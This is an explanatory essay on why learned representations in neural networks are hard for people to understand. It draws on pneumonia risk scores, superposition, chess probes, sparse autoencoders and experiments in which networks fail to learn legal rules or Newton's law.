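# Why explanations of learned representations are hard for people to understand, and why medicine, law and engineering demand them

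## What does it mean to say that a learned representation is inscrutable?

A learned representation is the pattern of numbers by which a trained model encodes its input. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot, or would rather not, write the rules of a task by hand. They set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. In a neural network, the function consists of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. The activations make up the representation, and what they stand for comes from training rather than from a designer's choice.

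A learned representation is inscrutable to a person who cannot understand it even with full access to the model. This is a particular problem in medicine, law and engineering, where people normally explain decisions using rules, causes and standards that were written down long before anyone trained a model. Pneumonia is a convenient example because doctors have a written rule for a prediction that a network can also learn to make.

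### The score and the network

CURB-65 is a score for estimating the risk of death in adults who come to hospital with pneumonia. NICE's *Quality statement 1*, from the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, gives one point for each of these findings:

- confusion (8 or less on the abbreviated Mental Test, or new disorientation)
- blood urea nitrogen over 7 mmol per litre
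- 30 or more breaths per minute
- diastolic blood pressure of 60 mmHg or less, or systolic pressure below 90
- age of 65 or more

A total of 0 or 1 means low risk (under 3%), 2 means intermediate risk (3 to 15%), and 3 to 5 means high risk (over 15%). An alert 72-year-old with a urea of 8.2, 24 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 118 over 70 scores 2. Five yes-or-no items allow only 32 combinations and six totals, so a doctor can remember the whole rule.

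A doctor can also dispute any part of CURB-65. *Six underlying health conditions strongly influence mortality based on pneumonia severity*, a Japanese cohort study, dropped the age item for part of its analysis because age describes the patient, not the severity of the disease. CURSI, a rival score for the elderly, replaces the blood-pressure and age items with the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure). Nüllmann, Pflug and colleagues (2014) compared the two scores on patients from a hospital registry in *External validation of the CURSI criteria*. *Predicting pneumonia mortality using CURB-65, PSI, and patient characteristics* reports that at one cancer centre, 24 of the 165 patients who scored 0 or 1 died within 28 days. That is 14.6%, in a low-risk band where mortality should stay under 3%. A reader can even spot a discrepancy of one symbol. CFPC's *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive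 Tool* (2012), a leaflet from the College of Family Physicians of Canada, gives the blood-pressure point at a systolic reading of 90 or below, so a patient at exactly 90 can score a point in Canada but not in England.

Now take a small network, invented here for illustration, that a hospital has trained to predict the same risk. Its inputs are six measurements: the mental test score, urea, breathing rate, the two blood pressures and age, each expressed as a distance from the average patient in standard deviations. A middle layer has ten units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds an offset, and replaces any negative result with zero:

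h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b)

The output layer weights and adds the ten activations, then squeezes the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀h₁₀ + c))

That comes to 81 numbers, offsets included. One of the ten units might look like this:

h = max(0, 0.8 × urea + 0.3 × age − 0.5 × diastolic pressure − 0.6 × breathing rate + 0.1)

For a patient with urea 0.5 above average, age 0.2 above, diastolic pressure 0.2 below and an average breathing rate, the activation is 0.66. Anyone can check the sum, but saying what it measures is much harder.

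A *feature* is a property of the input that a model encodes internally, whether or not people have a word for it. A *concept* is a category or property that people use in reasoning, such as confusion or low blood pressure. The unit above encodes a feature that no textbook names, which rises with urea and age and falls with diastolic pressure and breathing rate. The other nine units may more than offset the fall with breathing rate, so one has to check them before concluding that the model is medically wrong. In larger networks, several features can share the same units, which researchers call superposition, and a unit shared in this way has no single meaning.

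CURB-65, like the network, was derived from data. In *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital*, Lim and colleagues (2003) combined three prospective studies from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands and developed the score on 80% of the data. They wanted a practical tool, and the score gives one point for each of several findings that doctors already recorded and had names for. The difference is that people chose the form of this rule, whereas in the network they chose only the number of units and how the units connect.

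The score is a piece of *explicit knowledge*, which people can state as rules, definitions or causal claims. People show *tacit knowledge* in what they do but cannot fully state it. For example, an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any reading changes. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between formal knowledge, which is codified in textbooks, and personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience and is hard to codify. Medicine depends on both, and in its pneumonia guideline NICE tells doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement. The network does not fit neatly into either category. All 81 of its numbers are written down, unlike the nurse's knowledge, but a doctor would not recognise any rule, definition or cause in them.

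A *human-designed domain* is a field whose rules, categories or artefacts people made and wrote down. Law is entirely human-designed. Medicine is partly so, since pneumonia occurs naturally but people defined its severity bands and the decisions that depend on them. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that people expect explicit reasons most where they already have explicit knowledge.

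### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

People call algorithms opaque for largely unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three of them. On her account, the pneumonia network could be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret, because its readers lack technical training, or because of the scale and form of the computation. Selbst and Barocas adapted and extended her distinctions for lawyers in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018).

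Secrecy can cover a model's existence or only its workings, and disclosure remedies either kind. Firms hide the workings to protect a trade secret or because they fear that people will game the inputs. Selbst and Barocas point out that such secrecy is not unique to machine learning. A hospital that kept CURB-65 secret would leave its patients just as uninformed as one that hid a learned model.

If the vendor hands over the weights and the source code, most doctors still cannot read them. They lack the training, but they could take a course or hire an expert. CURB-65 also requires some training, since a layperson may not know what diastolic pressure is.

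The hired expert now has every number and knows what each operation does, but still faces rules that are, in Selbst and Barocas's words, "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They reserve the word "inscrutability" for this difficulty. Their test is whether a person can mentally work out the model's outputs from its inputs, at least for some of the variables. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls this simulatability. Selbst and Barocas treat it as a minimum and admit that it is a thin notion of understanding, because someone could pass the test with no idea why the model behaves as it does.

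A model is easier to simulate if it is linear (equal changes in an input produce equal changes in the output), monotonic (the output moves in only one direction as an input rises), continuous (no sudden jumps) and low in dimension (few variables). CURB-65 is not continuous, since a patient gains a point on turning 65, but it is still easy to follow because it has few thresholds and all of them are written down. It is also monotonic, and the score is a simple sum of points. The network is continuous but not linear. It need not be monotonic either, since a rise in urea can raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another, depending on which units are at zero.

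With 81 numbers, the expert could still plot some curves and work out a fair amount. But Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, note that medical diagnostic models often contain millions of parameters, far more than human short-term memory can hold. They use Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, where experts inspecting a model cannot say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity, where they cannot say how the data produced the weights. Training opacity arises partly because small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the final model.

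A representation can be inscrutable because of its features as well as its size. The pneumonia network's inputs are a doctor's own measurements, but a network that works from chest X-rays starts from pixels and has to form its own features. Selbst and Barocas note that some of these features may have no equivalent in human thought. They consider this less pressing for their subject, because the models that lenders use mostly take variables that experts picked by hand, but the problem is harder to set aside in medical imaging.

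*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* makes the same threefold division and adds that better regulation and education can ease secrecy and lack of training, while complexity is "inherent to machine learning". That last claim is too broad, because a short scorecard fitted to data is also learned from examples, and a doctor can follow it. Inscrutability is a matter of degree and depends on both the model and the reader.

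Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are fully explainable. On one classic account, an explanation is a valid deduction of an event from law-like premises and observed facts. Replacing one premise with a hundred that jointly entail it keeps the deduction valid but makes it harder to follow. They conclude that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but does not make a network less explainable. By that standard, the 81 numbers and the patient's measurements already explain a predicted risk of 9%. This seems right, but the doctor still cannot follow the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for turning such an explanation into one that people understand better.

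### Rules that people can follow and still not make sense of

Suppose the hospital gives up on the network and instead adds a sixth item to CURB-65, a point for patients with blood group B, because the item improves predictions in its records. (This finding is made up.) Any doctor could quickly apply the longer score, and nothing about it is inscrutable. Most would still hesitate to use it because they could not say why blood group should matter.

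Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive when people have no intuition about the relationship it relies on. They avoid "counterintuitive", which suggests the opposite of what one expected, and "unintuitive", which suggests a surprise that clears up once someone explains it. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. A person could understand that rule and still have no idea of the reason for it.

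Inscrutable and nonintuitive models need different kinds of explanation. An inscrutable model needs a description of its rules that a person can understand. If a model is only nonintuitive, people already have that description and want to know why the rules are what they are. A model can have both faults, and fixing the first may reveal the second. For example, someone who reduces a network to a readable rule may find that the rule uses blood group for no obvious reason.

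Selbst and Barocas doubt that the common proposal to base models on causes instead of correlations would help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be as complex and unexpected as any correlation. They think people who demand intuitive rules want a way to judge whether the basis of a decision is sound. That demand is reasonable, but intuition is unreliable for judging true patterns that nobody had thought of, which are the ones that make machine learning worth using.

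### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

Suppose the network estimates a patient's risk at 18%, the doctor admits her, and her family asks why. The doctor could report which measurements raised the estimate, and by how much. If the report is correct, it is a *faithful explanation*, an account of what caused the model's output. Or the doctor could say that the patient is 80, confused and breathing 32 times a minute, which gives her a CURB-65 score of 3 and puts her at high risk. That is a *justification*, a set of reasons that make a decision acceptable by the standards of its field, whatever caused the decision.

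An explanation can be faithful to what a network computed without justifying its decision, and the reverse is also possible. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) cites a breast cancer classifier that predicted cancer accurately because it had picked up on the scanner's resolution. A faithful explanation would include the resolution, which no doctor could use to defend a diagnosis. The score of 3 justifies admitting the patient, even though the network never computed it.

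Doctors do not always meet the stricter standard. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes a responsible diagnostician as someone who can trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues observe that experts' explanations often do not match the process that produced their judgements, and that people rely on these explanations anyway. They use this to defend post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training for a model that was not built to be readable. They add that figures on a system's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output without seeing how it works. The comparison with human experts is fair when the aim is justification, but weaker when someone has to find a fault in the model, because a plausible reconstruction can leave out the scanner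 resolution.

Finding faults is mostly the developer's job. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists "Is the system working as intended?" among the questions that matter to system builders, and only a faithful explanation helps answer it. Gilpin and colleagues call explanations for developers "inside" explanations and complain that existing methods produce little else. Doctors need some of both kinds of explanation. Suresh and colleagues write that physicians have to reconcile an output with their clinical expectations and then justify the recommendation to the patient.

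People affected by a system's decision tend to ask whether it treated them fairly and what they could do differently next time. Answering the first question requires a justification, while answering the second requires a faithful explanation. In an example from Gilpin and colleagues, a refused borrower might have got the loan with another $1,000 a month in income. Telling the borrower this is useful only if the model actually responds to income that way. According to Selbst and Barocas, the law is mostly concerned with whether the basis of a decision meets norms such as antidiscrimination and due process. A regulator is therefore looking for a justification, but needs a faithful account of the model to know what has to be justified.

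*Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* describes a scheme that sorts transparency in healthcare by audience, with an "insider" layer for developers, an "internal" one for health professionals and an "external" one for patients. Suresh and colleagues distrust such divisions because one person's needs change with experience and people in different roles can share the same need. They give the example of physicians and patients, who are often well placed to report a system's errors in practice, which is a kind of debugging.

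## Why do a network's features not match the concepts people use?

The pneumonia unit that mixes urea, age, diastolic pressure and breathing rate is invented, but real networks contain many units that are just as hard to name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report that some units in vision models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but that such units seem rare in large language models. Units are hard to name partly because the way networks store features can scramble even a concept that people know well. Networks can also learn features for which people have no concept.

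### Different units can give the same output

Training changes the weights only to make the outputs fit the examples. If two sets of units produce the same outputs, ordinary training does not favour the one that is easier for people to understand.

Suppose the last step of a network is y = 3a + b, where the unit a measures a patient's temperature and b the heart rate, both as distances from the average. Now replace the two units with

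u = (a − b)/√2

v = (a + b)/√2

and change their weights from 3 and 1 to 2/√2 and 4/√2. The output is the same as before:

(2/√2)u + (4/√2)v = (a − b) + 2(a + b) = 3a + b

For a = 2 and b = 1, the original units give 6 + 1 = 7. The new units, with values 0.71 and 2.12, give 1 + 6 = 7. No one could distinguish the two versions by testing their outputs, yet neither u nor v measures temperature or heart rate alone. The new units are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees. Any other angle would work too, but each unit measures one thing only at multiples of 90 degrees.

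Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. They say such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that its axes are no more special than any other direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the same of the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

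This freedom shrinks where each unit passes through a nonlinearity. If the network replaces negative values of u and v with zero, as the pneumonia network does with its units, a patient with a = 1 and b = 2 has u = −0.71, which becomes 0. The output is then 6 instead of 5. Turning the units now changes what the network computes, which gives features some tendency to line up with single units. Elhage and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee alignment. The pneumonia unit, for example, is still a mixture even though it passes through a nonlinearity.

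### More features than units

Someone who knew the angle could turn u and v back into temperature and heart rate. That remedy fails under superposition, when a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a network that reads doctors' notes has to record fever, rash and cough with only two units. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

fever = (1, 0)

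rash = (−0.5, 0.87)

cough = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions for whatever the note mentions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the results. Two features with directions at right angles would not affect each other's readings. At 120 degrees, each feature adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two, an effect researchers call interference.

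| In the note | Activations | Readings for fever, rash, cough | With negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fever and rash | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When fever occurs alone, the nonlinearity removes the interference and the reading is exact. When fever and rash occur together, each reads at half strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel out, and the note has the same representation as one that mentions none of them.

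Storing more features than there are dimensions therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 5% of notes, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of notes. If each appears in half the notes, two or more appear together in 50%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and found that the networks stored more features when each appeared less often. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

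Neither of the two units in the table stands for fever, rash or cough. A value of −0.5 on the first unit could mean either rash or cough, and rotating the axes does not help because two axes cannot line up with three directions. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

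Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Units that respond to several unrelated things are common in these models, but they don't prove superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues showed that such units can form even when a network has enough units for all its features.

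### Patterns that people do not perceive

Doctors have a word for each feature discussed so far, but networks may also rely on patterns that nobody has named because nobody can see them. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's output.

For example, a classifier could multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, measured from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 changes the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This may be enough to change the classifier's answer, even though a person sees no difference in the picture.

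*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises an influential explanation from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argued that classifiers depend heavily on non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the right label in ordinary data but stop doing so after a small disturbance. On this view, the classifier uses real information that people miss. If a melanoma classifier relies on surgeons' skin markings, a doctor can see the markings once someone points them out, but a faithful explanation based on non-robust features would refer to something its reader could not see.

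Later work has disputed this account. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation of adversarial examples has won wide acceptance after nearly a decade of research. They propose that these examples result from interference between features that share units. The interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features that share units with the target, and the small effects add up. This would explain why the alterations look like meaningless noise. They think superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

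If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some features have no human counterpart, and even with a perfect tool for reading the network, people would only learn that none exists. If interference is the main cause, the features could all be familiar, and the weakness would come from how the network packs them together.

Elimadi tries to combine the two ideas. He trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, 30 of them strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 faint (multiplied by 0.2). Networks trained partly on inputs disturbed by an attack dropped exactly the 70 faint features every time, which reduced superposition, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels of sparsity. This is weak evidence about real classifiers, because "non-robust" here only means faint, and a disturbance of a given size will swamp a faint signal almost by definition. Elimadi acknowledges that his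 networks only reconstruct numbers, which is far from classifying real data.

### Chess concepts that fade in the later layers

A network can also encode a human concept at one stage of its computation and apparently lose it later. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They looked for six concepts that chess players use: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the queen's side, pawn advances on the king's side, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts (squares deep in the opponent's half where pawns protect a knight).

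Their tool was the probe, a small model that takes a network's activations and predicts whether a concept is present. They trained three types on positions that experts had labelled:

- a concept vector, which is a direction using few dimensions along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it
- logistic regression, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary
- a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole position, not just those for the chosen move

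Lomasov and colleagues applied the probes to layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the transformer's 18 layers. The best probes reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the representations that help the transformer win games diverge from those that match human thinking. The later layers serve only to predict good moves, and human categories may not be the best way to do that.

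A probe can also fail because the network now encodes the concept differently. Suppose that in an early layer one unit is positive whenever a knight has an outpost. In a later layer, two units with values of 1 or −1 might carry the same information by having the same sign when there is an outpost and opposite signs when there isn't. The average activation could then be (0, 0) both for positions with an outpost and for those without, in which case logistic regression finds no direction that separates them and does no better than guessing.

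The small neural network would miss this encoding too, because it processes each dimension separately and then adds the results. It also scored lower than logistic regression on all six concepts in standard chess, although with suitable weights it could have reproduced logistic regression exactly. It most likely fitted the data poorly, so its failure in the later layers is weak evidence that the concepts are no longer there. Alternatively, the transformer may have already used the concept by layer 15 and kept only its effect on the choice of move.

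The high scores in the early layers are also open to question. The transformer's input contains the board and the move, which are enough to determine whether a pawn has advanced, so a probe that succeeds at layer 2 may show only that the board is still easy to read there. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about networks, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a successful probe establishes a correlation between activations and a concept. To show that the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades evidence about features on a similar scale, from a feature's presence in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation. The chess study does not test whether changing the activations changes the output.

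Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. They report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20%, but their table shows smaller falls, of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. They infer that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. This is still plausible, because the transformer plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. But they trained these probes on standard chess, so part of the fall may come from the probes rather than the transformer.

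The study shows that simple tools have more trouble finding human concepts in the later layers. This matters for explanation because those layers are closest to the decision. The later layers may still contain things a person could learn. Grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. To find features without a list, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into candidate features. It takes the activations h from one point in the original network, turns them into a much longer list z, and rebuilds h from that list:

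z = max(0, W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂z

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second is a penalty on the sum of z's entries, which drives all but a few of them to zero for any one input. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Engineers usually fix the length of every column at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser.

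The AI company Anthropic applied this method to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the largest autoencoder had about 34 million entries, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Such results are impressive because they show that a feature with a human label can affect the output in a way that fits the label.

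Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a second language model does it. The model reads passages that activate a feature, writes a label describing the feature, and then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the label's score. The label therefore depends on where the feature is active, not on how it affects the output. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can be high even for random structure.

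Labels can also be wrong about when a feature is active. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that may stay off for the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word is active instead. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the first letter. Ronge and colleagues tested autoencoders on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and reproduced the basic results, but had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. They also found that the effect of turning a feature up depended on the layer, the context and how far it was turned up.

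A harder problem is that the same activations can have several decompositions. In the example with the doctors' notes, fever and rash together give the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can represent these as fever at strength 1 plus rash at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare entry could represent it as a single feature, "fever with rash", with a penalty of λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly. If the two symptoms often occur together, training will tend to favour the combined feature, whether or not the original network processed them as one feature.

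*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an even simpler case, adapted here to medicine. A unit is on for half of all patients. Half the patients may have a condition that always switches it on, while it stays off for everyone else. Or only a quarter may have the condition, which still always switches the unit on, but the unit also comes on in a third of the other patients. Both accounts predict the same data (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). But when the unit is on, the patient certainly has the condition under the first account and has only a 50% chance of having it under the second.

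This ambiguity appears when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features come back. Common, clear features are more stable.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and a decomposition may similarly be good for one purpose and poor for another. This is sensible advice for researchers who can choose their purpose, but it is less help to a patient who wants to know why a model flagged her if two equally good decompositions lead to different explanations.

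### Evidence that networks and people share features

Networks do sometimes learn features that match human concepts. Many word embeddings contain directions that correspond to human categories, so subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues note that similar units, such as curve detectors, appear in many separately trained vision models. Some researchers expect language models and people to arrive at similar concepts because both learn about the same world, which is called the natural abstraction hypothesis.

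A related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), is that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models, and even with the human brain, overwhelming. It also says that there is no agreement on what the models are converging towards, and that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears on only one type of measure, neighbour overlap. To measure this overlap, researchers list the pictures that each of two models places closest to a given picture, count how many appear on both lists, and repeat this for every picture.

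*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making models wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. The study corrected for this by using shuffled data to estimate the scores expected by chance. After the correction, measures that compare whole representations showed little convergence, but neighbour overlap still showed convergence. Models agreed on which items are close together but not on how close they are. The dispute continues, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can itself remove the evidence of overall convergence when applied to the highest score across many layers.

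Even complete convergence between models would not make them understandable to people. Rotating a set of units by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, so each input has the same neighbours whether it is measured with units a and b or with u and v. Two models could therefore score 100% on neighbour overlap even if only one has units that a doctor could name. Models can also converge on a feature that people would reject, such as the scanner resolution that the breast cancer classifier picked up.

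Comparing a model with people's own judgements is more relevant. Researchers can show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and check whether the model places the same picture furthest from the other two. Agreement would suggest that the model groups things roughly as people do. But people often rely on tacit knowledge to make such judgements, so agreement does not provide the explicit reasons that doctors or lawyers ask for.

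*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for shared structure. A list of concepts is not enough to encode a sentence, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. The researchers hypothesize that networks combine each word with its role, such as subject or object, and add up the pairs. To test this, they fitted an equation with this structure to networks' activations, then replaced the activations with the equation's output. The networks behaved almost as before. The researchers found the structure in seven large language models and studied one in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

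They also edited the structure. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This shows that the network's behaviour depends on the structure. The chess study lacks this kind of intervention.

McCoy and colleagues also explain why people had not noticed such structure by looking at the activations. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, a network could encode the letters CA as (3, 1), which is easy to read. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as with temperature and heart rate, changes this to (1.41, 2.83). The next layer's weights can undo the rotation, but a person looking at the new numbers would not recognise the letters.

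An unreadable representation can still contain familiar concepts in a familiar arrangement. McCoy and colleagues could find them because people already knew that sentences have subjects and objects and fractions have numerators and denominators, so the researchers could write these roles into their equation before fitting it. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and roles for a chest X-ray.

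## Does a model that predicts well in a rule-governed field learn the rules?

When people already know the true rule for a task, researchers can train a network on examples of the rule until it predicts well, then check whether it applies that rule. They have tried this with a legal entitlement, planetary orbits and simple sums. The networks predicted well in all three, but often used a different method from the one people had written down.

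### A welfare benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. To qualify, a claimant has to meet all six of these conditions:

- be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the UK
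- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away if the patient is an out-patient

In a commentary on Bench-Capon's paper, Verheij describes its question as whether a program can learn the rationale behind decisions from decided cases alone. Bench-Capon made up the rule so that he could check the answer, which he could not have done in an area of law that nobody fully understood.

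He trained networks on 2,400 computer-generated claims. Half of the claims met every condition. The other half consisted of six groups of 200, each designed to fail one particular condition, with the other details filled in at random. Every claim also contained 52 irrelevant items. Three networks, with one, two and three middle layers, then classified 2,000 new claims and got between 98.75% and 99.25% of them right.

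Bench-Capon next took claims that met the other five conditions and varied only the claimant's age and sex. Two of the networks approved even very young claimants. The third used age to some extent, but its age threshold was far too low, and the gap between the thresholds for men and women was 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. None of the networks used the distance condition.

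The networks could still score about 99% because a claim that failed one condition usually failed others too. A network that checks only four conditions will reject the 800 claims designed to fail one of those four. It wrongly approves a claim from the 400 designed to fail other conditions only if that claim happens to pass all four checks. Bench-Capon assumed that a random claim passes each check half the time, which leaves 400 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, or 99% accuracy.

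Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on a test in which each ineligible claim failed only one condition. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so these networks had not fully learned those four either.

Bench-Capon then trained new networks on claims of this harder kind. Two of the three learned the task and scored about 98% on the harder test. They got the five-year difference between men and women right, although both thresholds were still 15 years too low. They did hardly any better than the first networks on the original test, so that test could not distinguish a network with a roughly sound rationale from one that ignored a third of the rule.

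In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and also tried much larger training sets. These are their average results for networks with one middle layer. Each of the last two columns shows accuracy on claims whose outcome depends only on that column's condition.

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
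|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, failing at random | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, failing at random | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, failing one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, failing one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that approved every claim would score 50% in the last column. Training on twenty times as many random claims helped much less than training on better-chosen ones. But choosing them requires knowing the conditions, and someone who knows them has little need for a network. Bench-Capon thought real claims might resemble the better-chosen ones, because people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, but he warned against relying on this.

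He also tried to recover the rule from the network by training a reversed version that went from the decision to the details of the claim. He then ranked the details by how strongly they responded. Marriage to the patient ranked highest. Sex ranked below two of the irrelevant details, and distance and patient type barely responded, since any distance can qualify with the right type of patient.

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law. In their version of Dutch tort law, ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone has to pay for damage, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all the cases learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of the cases, still scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test. But imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person, had little effect on their predictions.

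Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to pay, only 16 depend on imputability alone. Since 250 of the 500 training examples came from those 912, a network was trained on about four cases that could teach it the condition. Getting every such case wrong would lower its accuracy on the ordinary test by less than one percentage point. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases without imputability. Their accuracy figures for the same test, 91 to 94%, imply that the share was between a half and three quarters, which would still be a serious failure in a court.

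### Ellipses and forces

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that gives the force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

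Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer's predictions relied on by briefly retraining it on small new tasks and looking at how it extended them to other orbits. Newton's laws use a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that also uses the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, whatever the new task is. The researchers created 100 tasks whose answers depended on the state through a simple formula. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

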